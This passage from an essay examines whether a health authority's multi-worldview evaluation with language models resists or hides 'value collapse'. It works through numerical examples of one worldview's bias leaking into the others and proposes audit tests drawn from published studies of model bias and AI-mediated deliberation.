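It could also publish each worldview's regret over several years. Suppose the rights-based worldview had a regret of 50 or more in nine out of ten decisions. Each decision might look like a reasonable compromise on its own, but people who hold that worldview could use the full record to make a strong case for a proportional share of future decisions.

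## Testing whether the procedure resists value collapse or hides it

A report with named worldviews, weights, scores and dissents could protect the health authority against value collapse or make a collapse harder to notice. People have argued for both, and the authority can test which is true of its own procedure.

### Two views of the same report

Those who think the procedure resists collapse argue that if the director simply chooses plan A, or follows a language model's advice, the choice still depends on some moral view, but nobody can point to where that view affected it. In the authority's report, every worldview has a weight and a score for each plan, so the remote community can look up the rights-based score for plan A, object that it is too high, and ask for a recalculation. Diamond similarly defends PRISM because its written mediation lets readers see the trade-offs behind an answer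 that might otherwise look neutral. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, call a formal voting rule a "transparent lever" because designers who want to give minorities more influence can change the rule openly. On this view, nobody has to be neutral as long as other people can find and correct the errors.

Sceptics reply that the worst errors never appear in the report. One official chose the list, one model may have written all four judgements, and one rule combined them. Choosing the rule was also a moral decision, and Baum and Slavkovik warn that combining preferences only moves such choices elsewhere, "often opaquely". *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* argues that the answers of seemingly neutral models already reflect a particular outlook, which is consensus-seeking, individualist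 and therapeutic in its language. If that outlook shapes the rights-based judgement, it also shapes the rights-based dissent, so even the objections are unreliable. The list also makes the result seem more authoritative than it is. A director who chose screening by herself would have to defend that choice, but with four worldviews in her report she can say that every view was considered.

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) contains a small example of how a procedure can hide value collapse without any dishonesty. Its prompt for training a model to write consensus statements requires a summary of all participants' opinions that also respects the majority's decision. The model first counts the opinions on each side to determine the verdict, then writes a balanced statement using arguments from all the opinions. The statement includes the minority's arguments, but the count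 has already settled its conclusion. Someone who read the statement without the prompt might not realise this.

Both sides could accept that a procedure is trustworthy if outsiders can check it against evidence it didn't produce, but they disagree about whether anyone will check it.

### How one worldview can leak into the others

Suppose one language model plays all four roles and tends to count total benefits whatever its instructions. Each non-utilitarian score is then a mixture, with a proportion m coming from the utilitarian score and the rest from the score that real adherents would give. The weighted sums become:

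- Plan A: 42.5 + 57.5m
- Plan B: 54 − 54m
- Plan C: 66.5 − 6.5m

Plan C wins if there is no leak, but A overtakes it once m exceeds 24/64, or 0.375. With m = 0.4, the authority would see this table:

| Worldview | Weight | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.40 | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Egalitarian | 0.25 | 46 | 60 | 66 |
| Rights-based | 0.20 | 40 | 60 | 54 |
| Care-based | 0.15 | 40 | 36 | 84 |
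| Weighted sum | | 65.5 | 32.4 | 63.9 |

The totals are the same as when the utilitarian role answered first in a discussion, but here no role has seen another's answer. Plan A wins although only the utilitarian worldview ranks it first. That worldview has decided the result by influencing the other rows, but the report would look varied because each plan ranks first under at least one worldview and three worldviews disagree with the result. If m rises above about 0.52, the collapse is complete, and A would win even if adherents of the other three worldviews all gave C 100 and A 0.

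The leak shrinks every distance between worldviews by 40 per cent, so the average falls from 51.7 to 31.0. A reader with only this table would have no reason to expect 51.7. Running the roles again wouldn't reveal the leak either, because the same model would make the same mistake.

Even with the right distances for comparison, the authority could draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose the model only makes its scores less extreme, moving all of them, including the utilitarian ones, 40 per cent of the way towards 50. The distances shrink by the same amount, but the totals are 45.5 for A, 52.4 for B and 59.9 for C, so C still wins. The authority therefore needs to know which way the scores moved as well as how far.

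### Six tests and their innocent explanations

| Test | Result that suggests collapse | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the roles with real adherents | The roles' scores are all shifted towards one worldview | The adherents exaggerated, or the model avoids extreme scores |
| Swap the underlying model | The recommendation depends on the model, with the same worldviews and facts | One model misread a prompt or scores more harshly |
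| Hide the labels from the synthesizer | The recommendation changes | The labels contained useful information, or answers vary between runs |
| Ask the model without naming any worldviews | The synthesis gives the same answer even when the judgements support another plan | The model noticed a factual error in the judgements |
| Vary the weights and scales | One worldview's favourite wins even when that worldview has almost no weight | The plan really does well under the others |
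| Track many decisions | Errors repeatedly favour the same worldview | The cases happened to suit it |

### Comparing the roles with real adherents

The authority can ask several adherents of each worldview to score the plans before seeing the model's scores. The leak into a role is the model's score minus the adherents' score, divided by the utilitarian score minus the adherents' score. For the rights-based role, plan A gives (40 − 0)/(100 − 0), plan B gives (60 − 100)/(0 − 100) and plan C gives (54 − 50)/(60 − 50), all of which equal 0.4. Real estimates would vary more, but if they stayed close together over many plans, a utilitarian leak would be the likely cause. The care-based score for plan B helps rule out timidity, since a 40 per cent leak would lower it from 60 to 36, while timidity would lower it only to 56.

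Most published comparisons of this kind concern social groups, not moral doctrines. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024) compared GPT-4's answers when playing a group member with answers from real members and with outsiders' imitations of members. The researchers turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how far GPT-4's answers were from the nearest real answer and the nearest imitation. In many cases the imitation was closer. They think this happens because online text seldom identifies its author's background, so a model learns about a group from outsiders as well as members. A model's answers for the remote community could easily have the same problem if officials and journalists have written more about it than its members have.

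*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) compared the opinions of simulated people with survey answers from real ones. Two of its five models were further from the human answers than a random baseline was.

Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) report a more encouraging result in *Value Kaleidoscope*. They had GPT-4 list the values, rights and duties relevant to everyday situations. When three people checked each item in a sample, all three approved 91 per cent of the items, and they suggested missing ones only 0.35 per cent of the time. The researchers also asked 613 people from varied backgrounds whether they agreed with 683 of the items, and found no significant differences between demographic groups across 31,000 responses. But agreeing that honesty matters in a given situation is much easier than recognising a whole argument as one's own, and paid annotators may not try very hard to think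 of missing items.

Asghari and Bialy's *Triangles, Justice, and AI* directly tested how well seven models could apply two doctrines, John Rawls's and Robert Nozick's theories of justice, to a society of sentient geometric shapes. One model showed a sophisticated understanding, while others gave confused or generic answers. The researchers did the grading, so the study doesn't show whether followers of Rawls or Nozick would have accepted even the best answers. *JaleesBench* (2026), which covers one religious tradition, and *FaithfulBench* (2026), which covers several, examine whether a model's advice upholds the user's professed faith. That is a related skill, but a model could advise a believer well and still represent the faith badly in a dispute with other worldviews.

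No published study appears to have shown committed utilitarians, egalitarians, rights theorists and care ethicists unlabelled machine judgements of the same practical decision and asked whether they recognise their own views in them. The authority would have to run this test itself.

An authority should decide how to summarise the adherents' answers before it sees them, because human results can depend heavily on the definition. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) used 100 human groups as its reference. The share that reached full consensus was 24 per cent by the dataset's usual method, which carries members' earlier answers forward, 52 per cent using the answers people submitted, and 57 per cent counting only members who had posted a message. An authority could likewise make its roles look accurate or inaccurate by choosing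 between the adherents' average, median and most common scores after seeing the answers.

### Swapping the model

If switching the underlying model changes the recommendation, the worldviews alone didn't determine it. An unchanged recommendation is only weak reassurance, because the models may share a bias, and Xu and colleagues found that mixing models made the cultural roles they tested only slightly more diverse.

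Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave eight models from six developers a survey with 42 questions and 119 possible positions. The researchers use "worldview" broadly, to include beliefs about what is real and what people can know. The models agreed on about half of the positions but disagreed about some matters that would affect the health case, such as collectivism, which only DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B endorsed. The researchers warn that the models "are not independent draws", because they share training data and methods.

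They also gave the models a questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive, and compared the results with those of 5,171 adults. On average, the models scored lower than people on all four scales and differed less from each other. Post-training may be part of the cause. One model scored within or just below the human range on every scale before post-training, and significantly lower on three afterward. If post-training has similar effects at different companies, swapping one company's model for another's won't remove them.

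The same study suggests that a short role prompt may leave much of a model's outlook unchanged. Telling the models that they were philosophers had no effect on the four scales and moved relatively few positions on the larger survey, while a 171-word contemplative prompt moved more than half of them. The authority should therefore repeat the swap with full descriptions of the worldviews, since a leak under the bare label "egalitarian" might shrink when the model has more detail to follow.

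The test should also use models from different regions. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) found that models' moral and political positions varied with where the models were developed and the language of the prompt. It also cautions that questionnaires may be a poor guide to how models behave in ordinary use, which is a good reason to swap models in the actual evaluation rather than rely on survey results.

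### Hiding the labels, or leaving out the worldviews

The names of the worldviews don't affect a weighted sum, but they may affect a synthesis written by a model. To test this, the authority can run the synthesizer 20 times with the usual names and 20 times with "View 1" to "View 4" in random order. If it recommends screening 15 times with the names and five times without them, the word "utilitarian" itself would seem to affect the recommendation. But the synthesizer might have inferred from the name "rights-based" that a low score meant a prohibition, so the authority should add any such information to the judgement and repeat the test.

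Hiding names isn't enough if the vocabulary reveals the worldview. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) changed only contested terms in matched pairs of political questions. The open-weight models, which anyone can download, switched sides in 16.9 per cent of comparisons, and three closed models did so in 4.2 per cent. An evaluation might therefore change if the clinic is called a "treaty obligation" rather than a "historic commitment". Wording with no political meaning can also matter. In *Measuring the Machine*, Google's older PaLM model gave different answers about religion when asked how important it was than when asked how unimportant it was. The authority should try several wordings in both conditions.

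To test whether the worldviews affect the recommendation, the authority can give the model only the fact sheet and plans and ask which plan to fund. If the synthesis recommends the same plan, the model's ordinary answer may already have been a sensible compromise. So the authority should also give the synthesizer altered judgements in which plan B is clearly the best under all four worldviews. If it still recommends its ordinary choice, for a reason other than a factual error in the altered judgements, the worldview judgements have little or no influence on its recommendation.

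Political research offers precedents. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) mentions studies that compare a model's default answers with the stances it takes while impersonating someone. But no one seems to have published a hidden-label or altered-judgement test of a complete worldview synthesis.

A model's default answers can have consistent gaps. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) measured how often models mentioned religion when answering everyday ethical questions, and *JaleesBench* reports that the study covered 27 models and 150 questions. The average score was 0.084 on a scale from 0 to 1, and most models were close to 0.1. Models mentioned religion more often in answers about grief than about personal integrity, and less often overall than the people surveyed expected. If the authority's list included a religious worldview but the synthesis still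 read like a default answer, it would probably leave out the religious reasons. A secular answer might suit a public body, but the authority should make that choice openly.

### Whether syntheses favour particular groups

Researchers have tested summaries of public opinion more thoroughly than syntheses of worldviews. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions. Another 4,500 people wrote their own opinions and rated machine-written summaries. The researchers used these ratings to train a small model that predicts how well a summary represents a given opinion, then used the model to score summaries by 18 language models.

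They collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether they thought their view differed from most others'. On tariffs, the summaries represented these self-described minorities less well than everyone else, by up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. On how AI changes people's lives, the gap was about 0.02. When software picked out the most unusual opinions instead, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. Randomly chosen groups of the same size had gaps of only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the result.

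The self-described minorities and the unusual opinions overlapped by less than 10 per cent. People who felt alone often held fairly common views, while some with very rare arguments didn't realise it, so the authority should check both groups. The first gap has a partly innocent explanation, because many self-described minorities wrote that they were unsure, and doubt is hard to summarise. The scoring model also leaves plenty of room for error. Its correlation with individual human ratings was about 0.48, compared with 0.20 for the best general-purpose model tested.

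The Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind, turns participants' written opinions into a group statement. One model drafts candidate statements, and another predicts how each participant would rank them. The system uses a voting rule to pick a winner, then revises it after participants criticise it. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), a study with 5,734 participants, people preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators.

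Tessler and colleagues compared embeddings of the statements with embeddings of the original opinions to see whose opinions had shaped the statements. They report that the first statements gave the majority and minority influence in proportion to their size, and the revised statements gave the minority more than its share. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* adds that the machine and the human mediators didn't differ significantly in how far they included the minority's position.

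However, *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) points out that participants' own positions were more likely to move towards the majority. The minority had extra influence on the text, even as opinion moved away from the minority's view. Perhaps the majority had better arguments, and Tessler and colleagues report no statistical relationship between bias in the statements and changes in belief. Still, an audit of the text alone would have missed the shift.

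*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) objects that an average across many groups guarantees nothing to the minority in any one of them. The machine's voting rule, the Schulze method, can override a large minority to satisfy a slight majority. The paper proposes checking whether the winner lies in the proportional veto core, the set of options that no coalition can block. In the simplest version, a coalition with a share w of the votes can block an option if all its members prefer more than a share 1 − w of the options to it.

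In the original health case, the utilitarian worldview has 0.40 of the weight and ranks both other plans above B. It can block B because those plans are 2/3 of the options, which is more than the remaining weight of 0.60. The other three worldviews can block A by the same rule, and no group of worldviews can block C. The check also detects the leak at m = 0.4, where A wins the weighted sum but is outside the core. The egalitarian and rights-based roles, with 0.45 of the weight, still rank both other plans above A, and 2/3 is more than 0.55. But at m = 0.5 the egalitarian role ranks A above B, and A passes. The check protects minority worldviews only as the roles represent them, so it fails when the leak is large enough.

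Chooi and colleagues tested their method on artificial preferences written by ChatGPT. The Schulze method and plurality voting sometimes chose statements well outside the core. Language models that wrote their own common-ground statements did well, but much worse when they weren't properly tuned to the population. Real people's preferences might give different results.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) generalizes from criticism of the Habermas Machine to argue that participants must be able to trace, contest and reshape how the system represents them, not just approve the final statement. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing people the rankings the machine predicts for them, so they can correct mistakes. The health authority could likewise send each role's scores to adherents before combining them.

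### Varying the weights and keeping a long record

With the adherents' scores, plan A wins only if the utilitarian weight is above 0.625. With the leaked scores at m = 0.4, it wins above 0.375. An authority that tried utilitarian weights between 0.30 and 0.50 would see the winner change from C to A and might conclude that the decision was close, even though C would have won at every weight in that range with the adherents' scores. Cutting the utilitarian scores by a little over 10 per cent would also make C win again.

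Setting the utilitarian weight to zero is more revealing. If m is above 0.625, A still wins, although adherents of the three remaining worldviews all rank it last. The authority would then still be following utilitarianism after removing it from the list. The remove-one calculation can't show why A wins, because it takes the roles' scores as given. A plan may also win without its main supporter because it is good by everyone's standards, so the authority has to go back to the adherents to find out which explanation is right.

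Rethink Priorities published comparisons of this kind using its Moral Parliament Tool. A person entered all the values, so the comparisons couldn't show whether one language-model role was influencing another.

A single decision may not be enough to tell a leak from bad luck. The authority should keep the scores and recommendation from every evaluation and note whose favourite won. A simple count of wins is misleading, because the utilitarian favourite might win often during an epidemic for good reasons. Instead, someone other than the director could pick 20 past decisions at random and ask adherents to score the plans again without seeing the old results. Suppose the new scores change eight recommendations, and in all eight the original error had favoured the utilitarian worldview. If errors were equally likely to favour or harm it, the chance of this would be 1 in 256. If the errors had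 favoured different worldviews, ordinary noise would be a better explanation.

Nobody appears to have published a record like this for any procedure that evaluates decisions from several named worldviews. Building one would take years, and the adherents would need to be paid, but the authority would already have most of the other data on file.
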